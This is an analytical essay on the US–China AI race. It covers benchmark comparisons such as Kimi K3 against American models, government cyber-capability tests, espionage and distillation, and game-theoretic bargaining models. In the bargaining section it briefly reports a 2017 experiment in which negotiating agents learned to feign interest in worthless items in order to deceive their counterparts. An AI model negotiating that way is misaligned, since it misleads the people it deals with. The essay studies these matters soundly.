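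DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure was genuine, but it covered only a small part of the cost. It came from the technical report on V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1. DeepSeek multiplied about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and noted in the report that this left out earlier research and experiments. In September 2025, DeepSeek added in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000. Neither number includes the cost of assembling the chips and staff needed to produce such a model.

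Later estimates confirm that the training run was cheap. Epoch AI puts R1's training at 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a month later, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's general index of capability and took about eight times as much compute. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored slightly lower and took almost 90 times as much. Anyone who concluded in January 2025 that a strong model could need surprisingly little computation was right, but it was a mistake to think that $6 million would buy a frontier laboratory.

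DeepSeek had published V3 and its cost about a month before the markets fell, so secrecy doesn't explain why people were surprised. Most investors had either not seen the information or not believed it.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup with roughly 300 employees, released the model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. About a week earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. The release surprised many people in Washington and Silicon Valley, according to Brookings.

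The day after the release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) opened by declaring that America's commanding lead was gone. Its main evidence was a ranking by Arena, a company that asks people to compare answers without telling them which model wrote each one. K3 had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see).

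Moonshot AI itself claimed less, conceding in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model's overall performance "still trails" Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and that the user experience shows "a noticeable gap". Moonshot published 35 benchmark results, and K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 on 30, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

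Moonshot's boldest comparison was about a single task, speeding up the low-level code that runs on AI chips. The company rated K3 as competitive with Fable 5 at this task and far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reported this as a claim about the model in general. Two weeks later Chris McGuire, a specialist on China and AI, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that Moonshot considered K3 comparable to the best American models. Moonshot's original statement was fairly careful, and its announcement doesn't contain this broader claim.

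On 23 July two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint test of K3's ability to attack computer systems. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two main tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The top level is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break through, which would be about 20 hours' work for a human expert.

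| Test | GLM-5.2 (best earlier open-weight model) | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The Decoder gives the American ExploitBench score in the table. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven.

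These results don't contradict Moonshot's, because its benchmark list contained no dedicated test of hacking. K3 can be near the frontier at building web pages and far behind it at breaking into networks. A company choosing a coding assistant would care mostly about the web page results, while a defence ministry would care mostly about the hacking results. The government results are also limited, because the testers could run only some of their tests on K3, which left its overall cyber score dependent on ExploitBench alone, and because the simulated network had no defenders.

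K3's high ranking did not last either. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked it third in the world in July. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, as Chan and Castillo report. K3 had not become worse, but a ranking taken the day after a release shows one side when it is strongest relative to its rivals.

Moonshot's K3 came closer to the frontier than "too compute poor" would lead most readers to expect, although SemiAnalysis can fairly say that it did not get there. The White House says Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and with data taken from American models, which may explain the result. If that is true, an analyst who counted only the chips inside China would have underestimated what Moonshot could train, and K3's success is weaker evidence that China can do without American technology.

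### Turning test scores into months

Most people express the American lead in months, and the number depends heavily on how they measure it. CAISI (2026) explained its method when it tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

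1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)).

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is one half. A computer finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the results, which gives every model a single score. A model's lag is how long ago American models reached the same score.

On CAISI's scale, V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than 12 times as high as V4's. V4 was about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

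DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. Much of the difference came from which tests each side used. V4 scored 90 per cent on a well-known set of science questions, against 96 for GPT-5.5, and 97 against 100 on one mathematics competition. The gap was much wider on a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private (44 against 78) and on a largely private test of abstract reasoning (46 against 79). A developer can choose benchmarks on which its model does well, or train it on problems very like the published ones. Near-perfect scores also hide differences, because the better model can't score much higher.

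The published error bars cover only a small part of the real uncertainty. If American models climbed those 460 points in eight months, they gained about 58 points a month. CAISI's stated margin of error for V4 is 28 points either way, or about half a month of progress, while choosing different benchmarks changed the estimate by six months.

CAISI is part of the American government, which has an interest in the result. It committed to its set of tests beforehand, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 did well. But the set may still happen to favor American models, and outsiders can't inspect the private tests.

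### Who says six months?

By autumn 2026 most of the published estimates of the American lead were between four and nine months.

| Estimate by | US lead | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | about 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro with US models, in five fields |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | best Chinese and US models, on an index of many benchmarks |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | best open-weight and closed models, on hacking only |
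| Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic, summer 2026 | 6 to 9 months | his company's view of the frontier |
| Sasha Baker of OpenAI, summer 2026 | about 6 months | her best guess |
| Chris McGuire, July 2026 | 6 to 8 months | his judgement after K3 |
| Jake Sullivan, October 2026 | about 6 months | his judgement of the frontier |

These figures are less comparable than they look. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones in cybersecurity alone. The best open-weight models are Chinese. The study found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched American models four months older on short tasks and nearly seven months older on long simulated attacks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI says it probably underestimates open-weight models slightly,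 because it did not try hard to get the best out of them. It also warns that the narrower gap may not last, because two American models made unusually large jumps in April 2026 that open-weight models had yet to match.

Epoch AI's average covers three years, during which the gap ranged from four to 14 months. Its separate comparison of open-weight and closed models gives an average gap of four months since January 2026. After K3's release, the newsletter Interconnects put the gap at perhaps three to five months, while Chow wrote that it had seemingly shrunk to weeks. Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*, and made one of the models behind that judgement, as the article discloses. In the same article, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said he didn't think anybody truly knew what was going on.

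Several of the people in the table have a policy to defend. Chhabra and Baker run national security policy at Anthropic and OpenAI, and they gave their estimates on the Freeman Spogli Institute's podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Chhabra argued there for export controls on chips and for action against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Chhabra said the lead could be closer to 18 months without distillation, but nobody can test that figure because it describes a world in which Chinese companies behaved differently. McGuire also wants to cut China off from American computing power. Sullivan was national security adviser under President Biden, whose administration imposed many of the chip controls. In The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*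 (2026), he attributes the lead largely to chips.

A lead of about six months suits a supporter of export controls because it is long enough to suggest that the controls work and short enough to suggest that they need tightening. Opponents of regulation can also use a short lead. In Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House, cites K3 as a reason not to slow American companies with rules. These interests don't make the estimates wrong, and Epoch AI, which has no such obvious stake in export controls, estimates the lead at seven months.

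The five speakers probably rely on the same few tests, though, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent measurements would be. McGuire, for example, cites the joint government assessment for his statement that K3 is about six months behind on hacking.

Statements are often most credible when they go against the speaker's interest. Moonshot had a commercial reason to call K3 the best model, so its admission that K3 trailed two American models deserves more weight than K3's benchmark wins.

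None of the tests behind these estimates covered internal models.

### How Chinese analysts see American models

Much less is public about how China judges American capability. Moonshot's benchmark table is some of the best evidence, and its footnotes show how awkward it is to judge American models. Moonshot took many of those models' scores from public leaderboards and the companies' own announcements. A third party ran Fable 5 in the test of low-level chip code.

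When Fable 5 refuses a request under Anthropic's usage policy, Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. Some of the scores that Moonshot lists for Fable 5 therefore include answers from Opus 4.8, and a Chinese reader who took them at face value could underestimate Fable 5. British and American government testers avoid this problem because they can test American models with the safeguards switched off. Fable 5 is also based on another model, Mythos 5, which Chinese laboratories can't query at all because Anthropic offers it only to a small number of organisations.

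Even so, China's security services seem to take American models seriously. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article on the dangers of AI. Chan and Castillo report that Chen named Claude and GPT as examples of systems that could make it easier to find software weaknesses and turn them into weapons. Like the American estimates, his warning comes from an interested source, since a security minister gains from drawing attention to threats. It also doesn't indicate how far ahead he thinks the Americans are.

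Chinese officials could reasonably fear the worst case, because the public scores may be too low and internal models may be better still. They have almost no evidence to put an upper limit on their estimate. American officials in 1942 were in a similar position, though they knew much less about Germany than Beijing knows about Anthropic.

### Who gets to check

Mistakes last longer when few people may see the evidence. In the late 1950s many American experts wrongly believed in a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in long-range missiles. The Army and the Navy disagreed, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that their dissent was sidelined and that information about the true Soviet forces stayed secret for years. Secrecy also makes it harder to bring the right experts together. Early in the search for a German atomic bomb, the physicists knew nothing about intelligence work and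 the intelligence agencies knew too little physics. Neither group got far until Groves combined them.

Outsiders can test claims about a released AI model. Thousands of people could try K3 on the day it came out, and government testers published results within a week. A report that a rival has made a secret breakthrough gets no such examination. The robotics researcher Missy Cummings, whose argument the Bulletin cites, warns that AI advances are relatively easy to fake, and that other countries may then spend heavily trying to match something nobody can do. An intelligence agency could show such a report to outside engineers before acting on it, but the engineers who know most about frontier models work for the companies in the race and have their own interest in what the government believes.

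## Espionage as a source of knowledge, error and alarm

Satellites can't see a rival's unreleased models and public benchmarks don't cover them, so a government that wants to know about them will probably have to spy. Its spies can tell it how far the rival has got. If they copy the weights or the training methods, the government also gains some of the rival's capability. If the rival discovers the spies, it may react with alarm that has little to do with what they were after.

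These effects can counteract each other. A spy's report that a feared laboratory is a year behind could calm a race, but the spy's capture could speed it up.

### Watching or stealing

A government that only wants to know how close a rival is needs just recent test results, the schedule for the next training run and perhaps some candid internal messages. These wouldn't help it much in building a model; to catch up, it would need the weights, or the code and know-how behind them. But employees who know the test results often know the methods too, and both kinds of information may be stored on the same network. A victim that finds an intruder can therefore see how far the intruder got, but this is weak evidence of what the intruder wanted.

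The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, sees only a "fine line" between monitoring a rival's progress and stealing the secrets needed to beat the rival. Players of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the AI race, sometimes do both in one move. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Chinese government team that secretly breaks into Alphabet, Google's parent company, to monitor its research and copy it.

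Suppose a company discovers an intruder and thinks monitoring and theft are equally likely. It then learns that the intruder reached the computers that hold the weights. Using invented numbers, say that thieves get that far in 90 per cent of cases and spies who are only monitoring do so in 60 per cent. The chance of theft is now 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent, only slightly higher than before. The company will still have to act as if the weights were stolen, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so it can't rule out theft by checking that the weights are still there.

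Even a court can fail to establish what a thief intended. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that the Google engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI documents to his personal cloud account from May 2022 to April 2023. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company. He told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. American authorities arrested him in March 2024, almost two years after the first upload.

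In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company and on an investment firm and three of its affiliates.

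The prosecutors had a named suspect, his files, his pitches to investors and an 11-day trial. An intelligence agency may have to judge an anonymous intruder's purpose in a few days. It doesn't need proof beyond reasonable doubt, so it can reach a conclusion more easily, but with a greater risk of error.

### Distillation

A developer can also acquire some of a rival's capability without breaking into its systems. In distillation, it puts many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" on the answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes one such project from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two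 languages, to improve an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer explained that distillation appeals to companies short of chips because they can reuse one expensive answer many times. The student picks up only some of the teacher's skills, and training it still takes compute.

Calling distillation espionage is a stretch in many cases. It is not illegal and developers around the world use it, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI publicly accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that these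 companies had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and had used intermediaries to hide who was asking. The agencies also judged that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy and that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 partly on answers from Claude Fable 5.

China replied the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited the country's progress to self-reliance, though she said she had not read the specific reports (Global Times, 2026, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM*). The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US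 AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Chinese officials had been a little more accommodating at private talks in Chengdu in July, where they said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments.

There is little doubt that Chinese developers distil American models, because Chinese researchers have described doing so in their own papers. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) draws on more than 80 papers and patents to show that military researchers have done it too, using answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

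However, the dates in the agencies' case against DeepSeek are inconsistent. They wrote that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek took data from a list of American models to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and long after DeepSeek first released R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, in which case they gave the wrong period. This doesn't clear DeepSeek, but it is an odd mistake in a formal accusation by three security agencies.

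Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies' disclosures nor Anthropic's, which blame seven Chinese laboratories, measure how much distillation contributed.

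How much of China's AI progress comes from distillation affects how Americans judge their lead. On the day of the accusation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). A company that only copies will stay behind what it copies, but if Chinese engineers made much of the progress themselves, Bessent's argument fails, and blocking distillation will widen the gap less than Washington expects. An official who correctly believed that Chinese companies copy could still seriously misjudge China, for example by stopping distillation in the expectation of the 18-month lead that Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra suggested and getting a nine-month lead instead.

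### Would mutual spying steady the race?

If each government had good spies in the other's laboratories, neither would have to assume the worst about what it couldn't see. MAIM depends on each side noticing the other's bid for dominance, and its supporters rely partly on espionage for this. The Cold War offers some precedent. Arnold notes that Washington and Moscow tacitly allowed each other some leeway to spy, but that botched missions still sometimes came close to causing dangerous escalation.

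The case for mutual spying assumes that both sides can spy about equally well. Arnold thought in August 2025 that China had the easier task. He called security at American laboratories "shockingly lax", even at the biggest, although he saw some signs of improvement. He thought Chinese laboratories were probably much harder to infiltrate, because they have close ties to a government that they must assist on request and that faces few limits on watching its own citizens and organisations. He also cited reports that DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials under both Biden and Trump, which suggests that American intelligence had not warned them.

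This last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because DeepSeek had published V3 and its training cost a month before the panic, and governments can overlook public information. The Reuters reporters also found Chinese AI less closed than Arnold's account suggests. They learned a good deal about Chinese methods from papers, patents and job advertisements.

China's habit of publishing weights narrows the gap further, as Arnold acknowledges. American companies gain nothing by stealing weights they can download, so an American spy in a Chinese laboratory is probably looking for unreleased models or new methods. A Chinese spy in an American laboratory could be there to steal secret weights as well. American officials will therefore tend to presume theft, often correctly, and China will find it hard to spy merely for reassurance. If a Chinese company discovered a much cheaper way to train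 models, American spies would have a similar motive to steal.

Spies also have to understand what they steal. Ding's documents covered the hardware and software that Google uses to train large models in its data centres. They might help someone build a data centre, but an analyst would learn little from them about how good Google's next model would be. An analyst can't interpret a stolen test score without having seen the test, and a stolen plan may describe a training run that the company later cancelled. Stolen weights are more informative but, like published weights, they reveal little about what the victim is training now.

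Finally, a victim may have planted what a spy finds. The American agencies recommended something close to this in September, when they advised companies to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) calls this the most striking recommendation, because the companies would not tell the user. The aim is to spoil the data that distillers use to train their own models. But a Chinese laboratory that tests American models through the same accounts would also get worse answers, and might conclude that the models are weaker than they are. The agencies say that Chinese companies already run quality checks to catch such tampering, so it may not fool them for long, but once they have caught it, they have reason to doubt unaltered answers too.

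### What better security hides

American companies have good reasons to protect their model weights, whatever the effect on Chinese intelligence, because criminals and terrorists could also use stolen weights. But the same measures keep out spies who would have reported to Beijing that there was nothing to fear.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Chinese leaders see a 40 per cent chance that an American laboratory is close to a system that could disarm China, and that they would order sabotage at any chance above 25 per cent. If a well-placed spy told them the truth, they would order sabotage only in the 40 per cent of cases in which the danger is real. If the laboratory shut the spy out, their estimate would stay at 40 per cent and they would order sabotage in every case. If they had started at 20 per cent, they would order sabotage in one case out of five with the spy, and never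 without the spy. So tighter security is most dangerous when the rival is already badly frightened, which is also when a company is most likely to want it.

A laboratory could in principle let a rival learn its test results while guarding its weights and methods. This would be much harder through espionage than through agreed inspections, because a security team cannot choose which files a spy will read.

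### Thefts that nobody notices

A company that doesn't know a rival has stolen its model weights will overestimate its lead. Suppose it is nine months ahead of the best Chinese model, judging by what each side has released and tested, and a Chinese group then copies its newest internal model. The real lead is now close to zero, but public comparisons still show nine months because the thief has good reason not to release a model that would reveal the theft. The thief may fall behind again if it lacks the chips or know-how to develop the model further. If the company sees a 20 per cent chance that this theft has happened, its expected lead is 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 months, but that average is a poor basis for planning because the real lead is either nine months or close to zero. A company that set aside six months of its lead for safety tests might not have that much time.

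American officials who expected the Soviet Union to have its first atomic bomb in 1953 didn't know how much Soviet spies had taken from the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed on designs from Los Alamos, didn't confess until January 1950, five months after the first Soviet test.

For AI, some of the most direct evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and companies such as Alphabet and Tencent and can take some actions in secret. Three facilitators pooled their recollections of 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. They recall the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets as "one of the most common things seen in all games", but give no count. The victims often found out late, when the theft threatened to make all their earlier progress worthless.

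Theft mattered most when one bloc led in research and the other in hacking, which the facilitators found surprisingly common towards the end of a game. Theft could succeed even when companies and governments had pooled their defences. When it happened in the last turn, some teams escalated to further cyberattacks or military force, while others opened negotiations. In some games nobody reacted, and both blocs went ahead with their most advanced systems.

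Accurate spying could be dangerous too. In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In one example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, China and Tencent learn through espionage or published research that Alphabet is pursuing the most advanced AI in the game, and respond with a cyber operation to halt the project or, if possible, steal it.

These games can show that such sequences are plausible, but not how likely they are. The rules gave each team a score for hacking power, made a high score one way to win and settled attacks partly by dice, so the designers built in some of the theft. Most players came from the United States and Europe, and their idea of how China's leaders would behave may be wrong. The facilitators also found that a build-up of military power could be less destabilising than a build-up of hacking power, which depends less on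 how often teams stole from each other. They suggest this may be because teams built armies in public but could prepare cyberattacks in secret.

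## How private information makes bargaining fail

Some teams in Intelligence Rising responded to a theft by attacking, although a deal would usually have left both sides better off. Fearon's model shows which deals both sides should prefer to fighting, and how private information can lead them to fight anyway.

### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*. Whoever wins, fighting imposes losses of *a* on A and *b* on B, so it is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. A should reject any settlement that gives it less than *p* − *a*. B should reject any that gives A more than *p* + *b*, because B would then get less than 1 − *p* − *b*. Any division that gives A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* is better for both than fighting. This bargaining range has width *a* + *b*, the total losses from fighting.

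In Fearon's example, two players are splitting $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

The argument needs three assumptions. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides disagree about what it is. Neither side can prefer gambling, so each must like half of the prize for certain at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. The two sides must also be able to divide the prize finely enough for some division to fall within the range. Fearon considers all three fairly weak, but the last is hard to defend if the prize is superintelligence.

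If he is right, several familiar explanations of war are incomplete. No world government stops states from fighting, but that doesn't explain why they would fight when a deal would be less destructive. Expecting a net gain from fighting isn't a sufficient explanation either, since both players in the $100 example expect to come out $30 ahead by fighting and should still settle. Private information can explain the fight because it makes a deal hard to find, even when both sides would keep it.

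### Demanding more at the risk of a fight

Suppose A doesn't know whether B is weak or strong. A would beat a weak B with probability 0.7 and a strong B with probability 0.4, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A makes one demand, which B can accept or fight over.

A weak B expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from fighting, so it will accept any demand up to 0.8. A strong B expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so it will reject any demand above 0.5. A can therefore sensibly demand either 0.5, which B will accept in either case, or 0.8, which only a weak B will accept. If A demands 0.8 and B is strong, the two fight and A expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

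Let *w* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B is weak. The larger demand is worth

0.8*w* + 0.3(1 − *w*) = 0.3 + 0.5*w*,

which is more than 0.5 whenever *w* is above 0.4. If A thinks the two cases equally likely, it expects 0.55 from the larger demand and 0.5 from the smaller one. So it demands 0.8, and half the time it causes a conflict.

A gains only 0.05 on average by taking this risk, while B's average share falls from 0.5 to 0.35, so together they lose 0.1. But A hasn't miscalculated, since even odds may have been the best estimate it could make. If A could see how strong B was, it would demand 0.8 from a weak B and 0.5 from a strong one, never fight, and average 0.65.

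*Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) gives the general rule. In the notation used here, A should take the risk when *w* is above (*a* + *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *d*), where *d* is how much better A's chances are against a weak B than a strong one.

| A's chance against weak B / strong B | Cost to each side | Safe demand | Risky demand | A takes the risk if *w* is above |
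|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 40% |
| 0.7 / 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.7 / 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 67% |
| 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 67% |

A more damaging conflict makes A more careful. A wider gap between the weak and the strong B makes A bolder, because it has more to gain from guessing right. Internal models are a worry for this reason, since the more a rival's unreleased work could affect the outcome of a conflict, the less confident A needs to be that the rival is weak before taking the risk.

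Fearon also works through a case in which both sides agree on *p*, but A doesn't know how much B minds the cost of fighting. A again does best to run some risk of war, provided its own costs are not too high. So Washington could know exactly how good China's models are and still ask for too much if it misjudged how much economic pain Beijing would put up with.

The example gives A all the bargaining power, since B can't make a counteroffer. Slantchev and Tarar acknowledge that when both sides have some power, several outcomes are possible, and in some of them nobody takes the gamble. Private information therefore makes this kind of failure possible but not certain.

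### A slowdown and chip controls

Suppose A is the United States, B is China, and they are negotiating an AI slowdown. Equal limits on training compute, with some relief from American chip controls, might correspond to the demand of 0.5. A lower limit for China, with the controls left in place, might correspond to 0.8. If the talks fail, both countries return to an unrestricted race, perhaps with sabotage and tighter embargoes, which harms both.

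Game theorists call B's hidden strength its "type". In these talks, China's type is what its companies can do but haven't shown. A weak China relies on distillation and smuggled chips and would fall further behind in an open race, so it might accept a lopsided deal. A strong China has an internal model close to America's best, or a training method that needs far less compute than outsiders suspect, and would refuse such a deal.

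An American negotiator who saw a 60 per cent chance that China was weak would expect the larger demand to yield 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. He would make that demand and accept a 40 per cent risk that the talks would break down. If he shared Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view of distillation, he would be more confident that China was weak and would think a breakdown unlikely.

Now suppose the negotiator puts the chance of a weak China at 70 per cent when the evidence supports only 30. He expects 0.65 from the larger demand, but on average he will get 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, less than the 0.5 he could have had safely, and the talks will fail seven times in ten. This miscalculation does more damage than the gamble alone, because it also leaves the United States worse off.

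Published estimates of the American lead don't help much, since they leave out internal models. Beijing also faces this problem when it makes demands. It will ask for little if it fears secret American models, but could ask for far too much if it decides that American talk of superintelligence is mostly marketing.

### Why the stronger side can't just say so

A strong B can tell A that it is strong, but A has no reason to believe it. If A did believe it and cut its demand from 0.8 to 0.5, a weak B would gain 0.3 by making the same claim. Fearon shows that, in his basic model, a statement that B gives up nothing to make normally changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war.

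He finds the same problem in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect on German leaders. Russia meant what it said, but it would have said much the same if it had been bluffing. A government can show that it is serious by sending a costly signal, an act that a bluffer would be unwilling to take, but some of these acts, such as mobilising troops, make war more likely.

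Sometimes one side can easily prove its strength to the other. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) describes the siege of Munfordville, Kentucky, in 1862. The Union commander, John Wilder, had refused repeated demands to surrender because he thought the Confederates might be exaggerating their strength. He told them that if they were as strong as they claimed, they could let him look. They took him along their lines, he counted their guns, and he surrendered without another battle. An AI developer could do something similar by letting a rival's experts test an internal model.

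Lindsey mainly argues, though, that a side may refuse to give such proof even when it is free, because the proof would help the other side fight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B has a secret plan of attack. B will win with probability 0.8 if A prepares for the wrong attack and 0.4 if A prepares for the right one. Winning is worth 1, and fighting takes 0.1 from each side. If B reveals the plan, A will prepare correctly, so fighting is worth 0.3 to B and 0.5 to A. If they settle and split the 0.2 they save evenly, B gets 0.4. If B says nothing and A guesses right half the time, fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to B, so B keeps the plan secret. A could still avoid a fight by offering B 0.5, but A doesn't know whether B has such a plan and may prefer to offer less and risk a fight.

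Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, it had no good way to convince Russian leaders of its army's strength. They wouldn't have believed general boasts, and a detailed explanation of how Japan meant to win would have made winning harder. The closest case in AI is probably hacking, because a government that demonstrates its model's best attack also shows the target which software to repair.

In Lindsey's model, overestimating an opponent can also lead to war. A government that does so may spread its defences to cover attacks the opponent can't make, which weakens it against the attacks the opponent can make. It will offer more to avoid a war, but not always enough to match what the opponent stands to gain from the misplaced defences.

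AI agents might handle private information better than governments do. Researchers in cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can reach and keep agreements, have looked at programs that can inspect each other's code. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* shows that such agents could reveal a secret on the condition that the other side uses it only to settle. Under the right conditions, this removes the waste that private information causes. Governments can't open their intentions to inspection this way, and today's AI agents can't do so reliably. Learning to bargain doesn't make an agent honest either. In a 2017 experiment at Facebook, Lewis and colleagues trained agents to negotiate over a set of objects, and some learned to feign interest in worthless ones so that they could "concede" them later.

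### Mutual optimism

If both players in the $100 example are certain they will win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split can give both of them that much. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin in a similar way, when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Political scientists use the term "mutual optimism" for cases where both sides expect to do well in a conflict and can't both be right.

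Fearon asks how two rational governments could disagree about their odds of winning a war. If they had the same evidence, they should arrive at the same odds. So either each knows something the other doesn't, or at least one is reasoning imperfectly about a complicated world. Both causes probably apply to AI. A company may know about a training method that its rivals haven't discovered, while experts who have read the same papers still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Sharing secrets could remove the first kind of disagreement but would reduce the second much less.

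In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue that two rational sides can't end up fighting out of mutual optimism, even when they have private information. They illustrate this with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

Alice rolls a four. On its own, this is a good roll, because Bob is more likely to have rolled lower than higher. But Bob won't agree to play with a three or lower, so if he agrees, he has at least a four. The best Alice can do is tie, so she should decline. Bob reasons the same way, so neither will play with a four. A player with a five then can't do better than tie either, which leaves only sixes. Two sixes tie and both players pay the fee, so nobody ever plays.

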